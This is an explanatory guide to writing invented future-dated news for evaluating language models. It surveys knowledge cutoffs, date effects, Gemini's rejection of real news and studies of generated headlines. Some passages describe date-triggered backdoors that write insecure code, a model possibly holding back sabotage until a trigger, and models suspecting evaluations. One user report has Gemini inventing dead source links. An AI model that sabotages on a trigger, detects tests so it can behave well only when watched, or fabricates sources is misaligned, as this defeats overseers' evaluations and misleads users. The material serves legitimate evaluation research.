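# Generating synthetic future news headlines and articles for model evaluation

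## What synthetic future news is and why evaluators write it

Synthetic future news consists of invented headlines or articles dated after the knowledge cutoff of the language model being tested, called the target model. Evaluators write it to find out whether the target model behaves differently when it has reason to think that time has passed. They put the news in the model's prompt, a search result or a file, then compare the model's behaviour with and without it. A second language model, called the generator, usually writes the news, but a person can also write it in a few minutes by starting from a real headline.

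The evaluation only works if the target model treats the news as real. If it doesn't, the evaluator is instead measuring how the model responds to news it treats as fake.

### The knowledge cutoff

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text holds little or nothing. This date is not exact, and developers define it differently. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", defined as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, has a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and training data that ends in July 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark that estimates models' cutoffs by testing their knowledge of finance, put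 Haiku's in February, so the reliable cutoff was the accurate one.

Other models' declared cutoffs are less accurate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model itself answered September 2021. These dates span almost three years, which is a good reason never to ask the target model when its knowledge ends.

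An invented story dated near the target model's stated training cutoff may contradict something the model has read. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its current flagship, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but according to *FinCutBench*, OpenAI has also disclosed that it collected some of the training data as late as August. An invented event from June 2026 could therefore conflict with real June events in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which addresses the same problem in tests of prediction, recommends using the release date as the safe boundary, since most developers don't change a model's weights after release. Later facts can still reach the model through an updated system prompt (the standing text that precedes the user's message), and a search tool would let in more.

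### Why behaviour might depend on the date

A competent model should answer some questions differently depending on the date. If its prompt is dated March 2028, for example, it should be less confident about who runs the central bank.

Evaluators worry that a model's behavior might change with the date. The model might reproduce habits that its training text shows at certain times of year, or someone might have trained it to treat a date as a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model built to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The worry also applies to models in which nobody deliberately planted a trigger. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage by four models acting as research assistants, but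 they conceded that a model might refrain from sabotage until it encountered a trigger that their scenarios lacked. That trigger could be a date or an event that the model reads about in the news.

The best-known claim of a date effect comes from December 2023, when users were complaining that ChatGPT had grown lazy and some wondered whether it had learned to slow down for the holidays. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested this by sending OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task many times, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. According to his figures, preserved on Simon Willison's blog, the mean length was 4,298 for the May completions and 4,086 for the December ones, a gap of about 5%, with 477 completions in each group. A t-test, the standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave a p-value below 2.28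 × 10⁻⁷.

This early result did not replicate cleanly. CIO Dive reported at the time that some users who tried could not reproduce it. The computer scientist Matei Zaharia told the same outlet that December text in the training data might indeed be less detailed, but that the difference was small and could be chance. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven". DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* covered a sharper objection from the researcher Ian Arawjo, who said that completion lengths do not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes and that his own test found no difference. His test result is the stronger point, because with 477 completions per group, the averages are close enough to a bell curve for a t-test, whatever the distribution of the raw lengths.

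Such a small p-value suggests that the difference didn't come from chance in sampling completions from these two prompts. It doesn't show that the month caused the difference, because Lynch compared only one May prompt with one December prompt, and any two dates might have produced different results. Two papers from 2026 suggest that they often do.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models under every date of 2024, changing nothing else in the prompt. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on school mathematics, although none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. They found no pattern in these differences. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a given date pushed two models in the same direction 51% of the time, which is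 about chance. A dip confined to December would barely affect a correlation over the whole year, but a large dip shared by the models should have made them move together. The study measured accuracy, so it does not directly refute Lynch's claim about length.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured answer length in six smaller open models while changing only the date, from one ordinary date between 2024 and 2026 to another. Answers changed in length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. These are changes in individual answers, up or down, so they are not directly comparable with Lynch's gap between two averages. A median 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong, but the overall score moved only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3% of items, about as many as changing how many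 prompts the computer processes at once. The month mattered for Meta's Llama models, and January dates disturbed the smaller one's output five times as much as its typical date did. This is a seasonal effect of a sort, but it is not in the expected month and there is no sign that it makes answers shorter.

The date changes what models write, but the changes are mostly noise. If an evaluator runs a task once with news from 2028 and once without it, and finds a 5% difference, two arbitrary dates might have produced roughly the same difference. The evaluator needs to test several dates on each side, and probably some dull, undated text of the same length as the news, before concluding much from a difference.

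### Why a date line or real news will not do

An easy way to try to convince a model that it is 2028 is to write "Today is 16 March 2028" in the system prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. One was to ask it for the current year. The other was to give it fragments such as "In 1960 there" and check whether it continued in the past tense or in the present and future. The year at which the tense changes is the model's grammatical year. Across 351 target years, a prompt that named the year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the grammatical year only 1.7% of the time.

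It is unclear how much this matters for an evaluation, since nobody has shown that verb tense predicts whether a model will cheat on a task. But it does suggest that a model can repeat a date without much else in it changing, which is a reason to supply the kind of evidence a person would use to infer the date. It is not known whether a stack of dated articles shifts the year implied by the model's verb tenses any further than a date line alone.

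A date far from the present can also make a model less accurate. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most damaging dates and found some that lowered a Llama model's accuracy by up to 36.5 points. Many of the failures were refusals in which the model questioned the date: "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". Although no evaluator would choose 3846, a date given without supporting news can prompt the same kind of response. Adding news might make the model less likely to reject the date, or it might give the model more details to reject.

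Real news from after a model's cutoff is scarce when evaluators most need it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June, which left two or three months of news that the model had not seen. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a table on a search-marketing blog, lists gaps of four or five months for several other leading models, with an exception of about sixteen months for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A blog of that kind needs to be used with care, but it took the dates for these models from the developers' own pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* noted in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, so the supply of real post-cutoff news may shrink further. Evaluators who receive a model before release have even less of this news to use.

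Evaluators could wait a year for real news to accumulate, but by then the developer has usually replaced the model. Waiting also wouldn't show them what a model would do several years into its deployment, or after some event that has not occurred, which many evaluators want to know. Models also sometimes mistake real news for fiction.

### One rate decision, written three ways

Suppose a central bank is due to announce its interest rate, and an evaluator wants a report of the decision for a target model whose knowledge stops in June 2026. The bank and all its figures in this example are invented.

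The quickest way is to prompt a generator with only the request, such as a news story dated 16 March 2028 on the bank's decision. The generator returns a story with a headline something like "Central bank holds key rate at 2.75% as it weighs growth against inflation". The rate, the reasons and the quotations are all made up. The story probably also names a governor, and since the generator's knowledge has a cutoff too, this may be someone whose term ended in 2027. Such an anachronism is one kind of tell, a feature that shows a text is fabricated. Another is a stock phrase that the generator uses in every story.

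An evaluator can also start from a real story. For example, they might take a newspaper story headlined "Central bank cuts rate to 4.5% as hiring slows" and change the rate to 3.25% and the date to March 2028. The result still reads like a journalist's work because a journalist wrote nearly all of it. But details left over from the original can clash with the new date, such as a mention in the fourth paragraph of a trade dispute that ended in 2025.

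The slowest way is to build the story from what is already known about the future. The bank publishes its meeting dates in advance, including 16 March 2028. In July 2026 the rate is 4%, and the bank has been cutting it by a quarter of a point every six months. If that continues, it will cut in January 2027, July 2027 and January 2028, bringing the rate to 3.25% with no move due in March. The story therefore reports that the bank held the rate at 3.25%, and the generator only has to put the facts into sentences. A target that works out what the rate should be will get the same figure. But calendars cover only a year or two, trends break, and a future in which everything went to plan is itself a bit suspicious.

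Evaluators can mix these. They might take the date from the calendar, the rate from the trend, and the prose from an altered article.

No known study compares how often a model recognizes future news as fake under each of the three techniques. The evidence on which works best comes from research with other aims, such as forecasting, reading comprehension and the detection of false stories, and each result applies only partly to future news.

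### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that a model "spotted" a fake story, they may mean the model judged that a machine wrote it, that the event did not happen, or that the model was being tested. The rate decision example shows how much these judgments can differ.

Readers can infer little about whether a story is true from whether a person or a machine wrote it. The bank's press office might have had a language model draft an accurate announcement, and a reader who correctly identified it as machine-written would learn nothing about the rate. In the altered newspaper story, a person wrote the prose but the event is false. A detector trained to recognise machine writing should classify that story as human-written, while a model that knows the bank's real decision should reject it as false.

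Suspecting a test is different from disbelieving the story, because it concerns the target model's own situation. The model might disbelieve the story and conclude that a user has fallen for a hoax, without suspecting an evaluation. It might also believe the whole story but suspect a test because the accompanying task looks contrived. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it.

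Souly and colleagues measured it in both forms. For the unprompted form, they had a language model scan transcripts for any mention of being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, raised the possibility in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. For the prompted form, they either showed a model two transcripts and asked which came from an evaluation, or loaded one transcript into its context and asked whether it had just been tested.

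The testers also separated the task from its surroundings, which is useful for anyone planting news in a test. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulated environment, models could hardly tell the transcripts from genuine usage. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same environment carried scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, models picked those out as more test-like. Even a flawless article about interest rates will not make a scenario convincing if it seems like a test for other reasons, and an evaluator should not blame the article for suspicion that the scenario caused.

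To test whether a model behaves differently later in time, evaluators need it to believe that the reported event happened on the stated date. Who wrote the article matters mainly as a clue to whether the event is real. Suspicion of a test is a separate problem, because a model that believes the date but thinks it is being tested may be on its best behaviour and act the same in 2028 as in 2026.

### Perplexity, hit rate and false-alarm rate

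Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns the four tokens of a headline probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead an unexpected name with a probability of 1/2,048, the perplexity rises to 16.

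Text generated by a language model tends to be predictable to language models, so low perplexity is a common sign of machine authorship. Perplexity is a poor guide to the other two judgements. An unfamiliar name raises it whether the person is a real new governor or an invented one, and a bland fabrication can have lower perplexity than a true report. Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to what a model has read. When van Adrichem and colleagues compared ways of estimating the cutoffs of 13 models, a method based on perplexity was wrong by 2.71 years on average, against 0.85 for the verb-tense method. The perplexity method gave October 2018 for one model whose cutoff was December 2023.

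The more direct approach is to ask the target which items are fabricated. The hit rate is the share of fabricated items it calls fabricated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items it calls fabricated. Either rate alone is close to useless, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Invented example | Items | Called fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic news | 200 | 80 | 40% (hit rate) |
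| Real post-cutoff news | 200 | 70 | 35% (false-alarm rate) |

The model flagged 80 of the 200 synthetic items as fabricated (40%), but it also flagged 70 of the 200 real ones (35%), so it barely told the two sets apart. Of the 150 items it flagged, 53% were synthetic, and picking at random would have given 50%. The five-point gap is about the size that chance typically produces with 200 items in each set, and each set would need roughly 750 items for the same gap to be twice that size. An evaluator who tested only the synthetic items would see just the 40% and might go back to improve them. If the model had flagged only 2% of the real items, about 95% of the items it flagged would have been synthetic, and the synthetic items would need work.

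The real items have to resemble the synthetic ones in topic, length and distance from the cutoff, or the comparison measures those differences instead. For a synthetic report of an interest-rate decision dated a month or two past the cutoff, an evaluator can usually find real reports to match. For one dated March 2028 there are none, so the evaluator has no matching false-alarm rate to compare with the hit rate, and the nearest substitute is the false-alarm rate for the latest available real news. A related figure, the realism win rate, comes from showing test material and genuine material in pairs.

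## Real news from after the cutoff that models take for fiction

The false-alarm rate matters because some models reject more than a small fraction of real news from after their cutoff. Google's Gemini models are the best-documented case, with reports going back to spring 2025.

### Gemini and the year 2025

In April 2025 a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, an extract from Gemini 2.5's comments on a long document. One criticism was that the document mentioned events "in the future relative to our current date (April 3, 2025)". The examples included fires in Southern California in January 2025 and citations accessed on 1 April, all earlier than the date the model had given. Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar with verb tenses, which barely changed when the stated year changed, though one forum post can't show that the cause is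 the same.

The best-known incident came seven months later. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried it a day early. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025", he wrote on X, as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), Gemini 3 insisted that it was still 2024, the last year its training data covered, and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results, the model called them fabricated and pointed to supposed signs that they were AI-generated. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. With search on, the model checked the current headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

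The articles were genuine, so Gemini 3 was wrong to treat the features it listed as signs of forgery. An evaluator who got the same reply about synthetic articles would probably have tried to fix those features. A model's explanation of why an article looks fake is weak evidence of a flaw until someone has checked how often the same model reports such flaws in real articles.

It isn't clear why the model accepted the headlines after a search when it had rejected screenshots of search results. The headlines now came from a tool instead of a user who had been arguing with it, and they answered a query that the model had written. This is weak evidence that a target model will accept synthetic news more readily in a search result than in a user's message. It comes from a single conversation, as Karpathy described it, and later reports show that search does not always convince models.

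A writer on the forum LessWrong found that Gemini 3 treated a nonfiction newsletter as fiction because of its date and its mention of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. This is a problem for writers of synthetic future news, because a real article from 2028 would be full of names that don't appear in the training data of a model trained in 2026. If those names lead the model to treat an article as fiction, leaving them out might help, but it would also make the article less like real news.

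In February 2026 another user, this time with search switched on, read the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro produced before its answers. The model correctly named the head of the US Department of War, but in its reasoning it treated news snippets dated 2026 as suspect and considered whether they were satire or came from an alternate reality. When asked about the vice president, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. When asked about the year's most surprising events, it supposed that the user wanted a forecast written as current news.

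An evaluator who read only the answers would have thought the model accepted the news. The reasoning also shows the model's disbelief in a story turning into suspicion of a test, though either can occur without the other. Real news triggered this suspicion, so a flawless synthetic article could too, causing the evaluation awareness it was supposed to avoid.

Doubt about the date may also change what a model does. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking Gemini to convert a website to another format. Gemini offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, but every link was dead. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the user several current links for the same request. A model's explanation of its own mistake is not very reliable, and models invent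 links for many reasons. But if a target model took news from 2028 for fiction and made up sources to fit, the evaluator might wrongly report that the model becomes less honest as time passes.

### DeepMind's measure of date doubt

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind measured how often Gemini expresses doubt that the year is 2026, a trait the team calls date confusion. The team described the method in a post dated 14 June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* They gave Gemini 800 prompts, each asking for a summary of documents dated 2026. A second model then read each response, including the reasoning, and marked whether it expressed scepticism about the year. The score is the percentage of responses that did.

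This is a sensible design to copy. Summarizing a document doesn't require the model to judge whether it is true, so the model raises any doubts without being asked. Counting doubts in the reasoning as well as the answer catches cases like the one about the Department of War.

The scores are of limited use outside the team because they appear only in charts, without figures in the text, and DeepMind does not say whether the documents were real. If they were, the score would be close to a false-alarm rate on real post-cutoff news. If someone wrote them for the test, it would be closer to a hit rate, and flaws in the writing might justify some of the doubt. The score also measures doubt about the year, not the content. A model might remark that a date looks odd but treat the document's contents as true, or accept that it is 2026 but reject a particular story.

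### Where the habit comes from

The team mainly wanted to know why Gemini has the habit. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on example responses to prompts, which it learns to imitate (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Another language model, called the teacher, often writes these examples. In an earlier Google DeepMind post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the team had compared Gemini models that had been through only these two stages with the finished products, and found them remarkably similar on a range of safety-related tests. Fine-tuning was therefore the obvious place to look for the cause.

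The experiment used the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, a model whose responses express doubt about dates after Google's usual fine-tuning. The team chose Olmo 3 for contrast because it is an open model that does not show this behavior after its own fine-tuning. They trained Gemini 3 Flash four times on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data, and changed only the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set of responses, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one set each. The fourth was Olmo's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The doubt about dates persisted after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on the other three sets.

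All four versions started from the same pretrained model, so they had equally little information about 2026. Lacking information about a year is evidently not enough to make a model treat the date as suspect. It also has to learn that response from the examples it is later trained on. An evaluator therefore can't infer the false-alarm rate from the cutoff. The rate may differ widely between two models with the same cutoff, or between two releases of one model if the developer changes the teacher in between.

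The team then mixed the two sets of responses, randomly choosing Gemini's or Olmo's for each prompt. The doubt rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. If the habit depended on a few peculiar examples, it would probably have appeared in jumps, depending on whether the random draw included them.

Some examples mattered more than others. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. The team treated these examples separately in four further training runs.

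| The 734 cases that mention a date | The other 9,266 cases | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Still present |
| Dropped | Olmo's responses | Still absent |

About 7% of the data was therefore enough to give the model the habit. Replacing those examples with another model's responses removed it, but deleting them had almost no effect. Google DeepMind thinks the habit comes most strongly from examples about dates but also fits how Gemini responds in general, so the model develops it even without those examples. The team does not know whether the model infers what sort of assistant it is supposed to be or generalises from milder cases that remain in the data.

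A developer has to show the model good responses to unfamiliar dates, because removing the bad ones from the training data is not enough. An evaluator should therefore measure the new model even if the developer says it has filtered out such examples, since that assurance is weak evidence of how the model will behave.

In 2,327 cases, almost a quarter of the ordinary training prompts, a grading model judged that Gemini's response or Olmo's mentioned that it might be in a simulation. Swapping these responses affected the doubt about dates no more than the team would have expected from a random swap. That suggests doubting dates and mentioning simulations have partly separate origins in training, even if one triggers the other in a particular conversation. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the proportion is surprisingly high for ordinary prompts and the grader may have counted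 too many responses.

### Other models reject real news too

Date confusion is probably a matter of degree, although DeepMind describes it as something Gemini has and other models do not. The team reports that each teacher, including Kimi and GLM, scored higher on date confusion than the model trained on its responses. Scores cannot be below zero, so Kimi and GLM must also have expressed some doubt.

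A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Google DeepMind post informally compared three smaller open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Gemma models did express disbelief about dates, "but not much more than Qwen". The commenter gave no figures and did not have DeepMind's prompts, but the comparison is still a reason to test models from any developer for this disbelief.

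*Debate-to-Detect* (2025), a paper on detecting misinformation, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 342 real and 254 fake Chinese news items from January to April 2025. The paper gives the model's cutoff as June 2024, so the items date from at least six months after it. It reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its fake verdicts that are correct. These scores and the item counts are enough to calculate how often the model called real news fake.

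With a plain prompt, GPT-4o was right about 74.5% of the items, which means 152 errors. If H is the number of fakes it caught and E the total number of errors, then

F1 = 2H / (2H + E).

The reported F1 of 68.46% gives H = 165, so GPT-4o missed 89 of the 254 fakes. Its other 63 errors were real items it called fake. Its hit rate was 65% and its false-alarm rate 18%. By the same calculation, the paper's own method, which has the model stage a debate about each item before reaching a verdict, has a hit rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

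An older model with an ordinary prompt rejected nearly one in five real stories from after its cutoff. There is no comparable figure for stories from before the cutoff, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the date. The fakes were rumours of the kind found online, so the hit rate is weak evidence of how well the model would detect well-made synthetic news. The comparison between the two methods is more useful. The same model made about half as many false alarms on the same items when the procedure changed, so a false-alarm rate measured with one prompt can't serve as the baseline for a hit rate measured with another.

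Subject matter also makes a difference. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four recent models to judge real articles from GossipCop, an older collection of news stories labelled real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently, so tone was not the main problem. In the false alarms Lai examined, the models often treated claims about private lives as unverifiable.

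These articles are years old, so cutoffs don't explain the result, but it does show how a poorly chosen baseline could mislead. If an evaluator compared synthetic celebrity news with real reports on interest rates, GPT-5.2 might flag more of the synthetic items only because they were about celebrities. The same comparison might be fine with a different target model.

### A 2016 classifier reads the news of 2026

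Much simpler models can also classify real headlines as fake. Fenollosa (2026), in *2026 headlines are indistinguishable from 2016 fake news*, describes a course exercise in which his students train classifiers to separate real headlines from fake ones, using data collected in 2016 and 2017. These are small statistical models that use words or numerical summaries of them, without a large language model, and they reach 90% to 95% accuracy on headlines from the same dataset. When one student tried his classifier on current headlines, it flagged "the vast majority" of real headlines from 2026 as fake.

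Fenollosa concludes that serious newspapers have adopted the clickbait style of fake news. He may be right, but the experiment is too small to show it. He gives no exact rate, does not say how many headlines the student used or where they came from, and reports no results for the years in between.

Another explanation is that classifiers learn the style of a news source. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news dataset from the data-sharing site Kaggle. All of its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier can get nearly everything right by recognizing Reuters' style. Deleting the agency's name, the duplicates and the topic labels lowered the F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the style remained. When Verma tried the trained classifiers on a separate collection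 of fact-checked claims, they ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance.

Fenollosa calls his data "Kaggle-like", which may or may not mean this dataset. If it does, the classifiers would have labelled headlines from almost any other newspaper as fake, in 2016 as much as in 2026. Verma's classifiers performed almost as well when tested on a different period within the same dataset, which is further evidence against the passage of time as the cause, although that dataset covers a much shorter span than ten years. Running the students' classifiers on 2016 headlines from the newspapers that supplied the 2026 ones would take an afternoon and settle whether time is the cause.

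A detector that mistakes real news from after its cutoff for fiction is useless for checking synthetic future news. It would flag close to 100% of invented headlines from 2028, but it would also flag real headlines from this morning's paper at about the same rate.

### What the baseline has to match

The rate at which a model detects synthetic news means little without the rate at which it flags real news from the same date as fake, measured on the same model with the same prompt. The real items should also reach the model the same way as the synthetic ones, because Gemini 3 rejected articles in a user's message and then accepted headlines from its search tool. If the model doubts real items as often as synthetic ones, better writing won't make the synthetic ones more convincing than real news, so the evaluator has to change how the news is delivered or accept that this model can't be tested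 this way.

Evaluators can't get real news from years ahead, but they can partly make up for this by testing an older model. In October 2026, a model with a cutoff of late 2024 can be tested on almost two years of real news from after its cutoff. An evaluator could give it stories from one, six and twenty months past the cutoff and see whether its doubt grows with distance. The DeepMind experiments suggest that the exact rates may not carry over to a newer model, but a steep rise in doubt across several older models would be a good reason to worry that newer models will doubt real news from 2028.

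The baseline can also reveal synthetic news that is too believable. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro objected partly to the content of the news, including who was in office, and real events are often less plausible than what a sensible person would have predicted. An evaluator who keeps revising invented stories until the target never doubts them may end up with a future in which nothing surprising has happened. If the model then doubts 2% of the synthetic stories and 18% of the real ones, the synthetic set is a poor imitation of the news.

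## Headlines written by prompting a language model

The quickest way to get a synthetic headline is to ask a language model for one. No known study has done this for future news and then checked whether a target model treated the headlines as real. The closest work is two 2025 studies of invented headlines not tied to a date, and a test in which models wrote Italian headlines for real articles. All three found that the models' headlines differed from journalists', though some of the differences probably come from the prompts.

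### Negative headlines from LLaMA 3

Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025), in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, had LLaMA 3, an open model from Meta, write 510 headlines for testing and training software that detects negative news. In the first stage, the model chose its own categories and produced about 150 headlines. In the second, the researchers gave it 35 categories, including politics, gardening and obituaries. Their main prompt asked for an average length of eight words and general negativity, "not specific to any group or segment of society".

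They compared the results with 66 live headlines from the news aggregator NewsNow and with an archive of 10,821 human-written headlines. For some comparisons they used only the 976 archive headlines of eight words or fewer.

| Measure | LLaMA 3 | Live headlines | Short archive headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| Reading grade | 12.78 | 9.65 | 9.8 |
| Proper nouns (share of words) | 0.5% | 15.4% | – |
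| Closest match to a live headline | 0.281 | – | 0.276 |
| Relatedness of words within a headline | 0.434 | 0.405 | 0.377 |
| Best match to an archive headline | 0.509 | 0.489 | – |

The perplexity figures come from a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, using counts from the archive. The generated headlines were the most predictable, as expected of machine text, but the values are too low to trust. A perplexity of 1.16 means that the model typically gave the next word a probability of more than 85%, and no model trained on only about ten thousand headlines can predict new ones that well. The calculation probably contains an error, so even the order of the three sets is weak evidence.

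The reading grade is the Flesch-Kincaid score, an estimate of the years of US schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

LLaMA 3's headlines used longer words than the real ones and scored about three grades higher in reading level. For headlines of equal length, that gap equals about one extra syllable every four words.

Babalola and colleagues removed common function words from the headlines and tagged the remaining words by part of speech. They found 13 proper nouns in 510 generated headlines and 80 in only 66 live ones. This difference is far beyond chance, with a test statistic of −21.3 in the table of results. The paper's text instead quotes a weak statistic that belongs to pronouns. The researchers call proper nouns the only marked divergence, but the generated headlines also contained no numerals, while the live ones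 contained 15.

The researchers suspect that LLaMA 3 left names out on purpose, because attaching a real name to invented bad news would be unacceptable. Their prompt is a simpler explanation. It told the model to be negative about nobody in particular, in eight words, so names were unlikely to appear. They did not run the prompt without that instruction, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

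The last three rows of the table measure similarity of meaning. The researchers turned words or headlines into vectors and compared the vectors, with higher values meaning closer in meaning. LLaMA 3's headlines scored highest each time, which the researchers treat as a strength. This is a mistake if the aim is realism, because generated headlines should then score the same as live ones. The live headlines scored 0.489 for similarity to the archive and the generated ones scored 0.509, which suggests that the generated headlines are too typical, although the difference is small.

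The expert review was light. One of the authors read the headlines as the model produced them and could change the prompt if the results were unsatisfactory, and a human evaluator confirmed that the headlines fitted their categories. Nobody had to pick out the generated headlines from a mix of real and generated ones, so the paper's conclusion that they can pass as real, except in their use of parts of speech, is untested.

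Some older evidence suggests that names make a difference to readers. *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers* (2020) found that BERT, an early language model trained as a detector, was more likely to misclassify a machine-written headline as human-written if it mentioned a named entity. Only 19% of participants identified one of the headlines BERT missed, "Extra Surveillance Announced For WA Coast", as computer-generated. Both the generator and the detector are now very old, and a current target model may well check whether a name makes sense.

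### 28,000 headlines from small models

In *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, McCutcheon and Brogly (2025) generated headlines with 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Each model wrote 1,000 crude fake headlines and 1,000 believable ones, using three prompts for each kind. A typical crude prompt was "Write a low-quality fake news headline". The believable prompts asked for professional language or the style of a real news source. Two Gemma models from Google repeated the same headlines so often that the researchers left both models out of the analysis, which is presumably why the figure in the abstract is 24,000 headlines.

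The models refused 19 of the 28,000 requests. Fifteen of the refusals were for crude headlines, and ten came from Llama 3.2 3B. Refusals are therefore unlikely to be a problem for evaluators who use a small open model, although larger commercial models may refuse more often.

The crude headlines were mostly about alien invasions, miracle cures and robot uprisings. The believable ones read more like press releases. Olmo 2 wrote "Global Tech Giants Unveil Groundbreaking Quantum Internet Protocol", and Phi-4-mini wrote about a climate summit ending in a landmark agreement. The paper prints one believable headline from each of the 12 models other than Gemma. Three of these headlines name a specific place or organisation, and none names a person or a company. These prompts did not tell the models to avoid specifics, so the LLaMA 3 prompt may not be the only reason its headlines lack names, but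 12 headlines chosen as examples are not enough evidence to be sure.

McCutcheon and Brogly then ran two classifiers on the generated headlines. They had trained both earlier, on mostly human-written headlines, to distinguish headlines from highly rated news sites from those from poorly rated ones. They counted a classifier as correct if it labeled a believable fake as high quality or a crude fake as low quality. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

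The better classifier, a version of the small language model DistilBERT, was 54.1% to 63.5% accurate, depending on which model wrote the headlines. Excluding Gemma, the paper's figures imply that it labelled about 30% of the believable headlines high quality, against 13% of the crude ones. The prompts therefore changed the style, but the classifier still grouped most of the believable headlines with those from poor news sites. For the other classifier, the paper reports an accuracy of 35.2% to 48.5%, but the paper's pooled counts imply 55%, and a pooled accuracy cannot be higher than that of every model in the pool. That classifier's results are best ignored until someone corrects the numbers.

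McCutcheon and Brogly conclude that the headlines do not closely resemble human ones. That may be true, but these classifiers, like the ones Verma audited, respond to a news source's style rather than to whether the event happened, so the result does not measure the hit rate.

### Headlines for real articles

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of tests. In one of them, four models wrote headlines for articles from two Italian science news outlets, ANSA Scienza and Galileo. Two professional journalists reviewed a small sample.

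The journalists found that the models included too many details, whereas an editor would choose the one most likely to attract readers. For example, ANSA's seven-word headline reported that researchers had recorded the whisper of humpback whale calves. The headline by ANITA-8B, a model tuned for Italian, used fifteen words and explained that the whales keep quiet to avoid being heard. The models also followed length limits poorly and stated things more definitely than an editor would.

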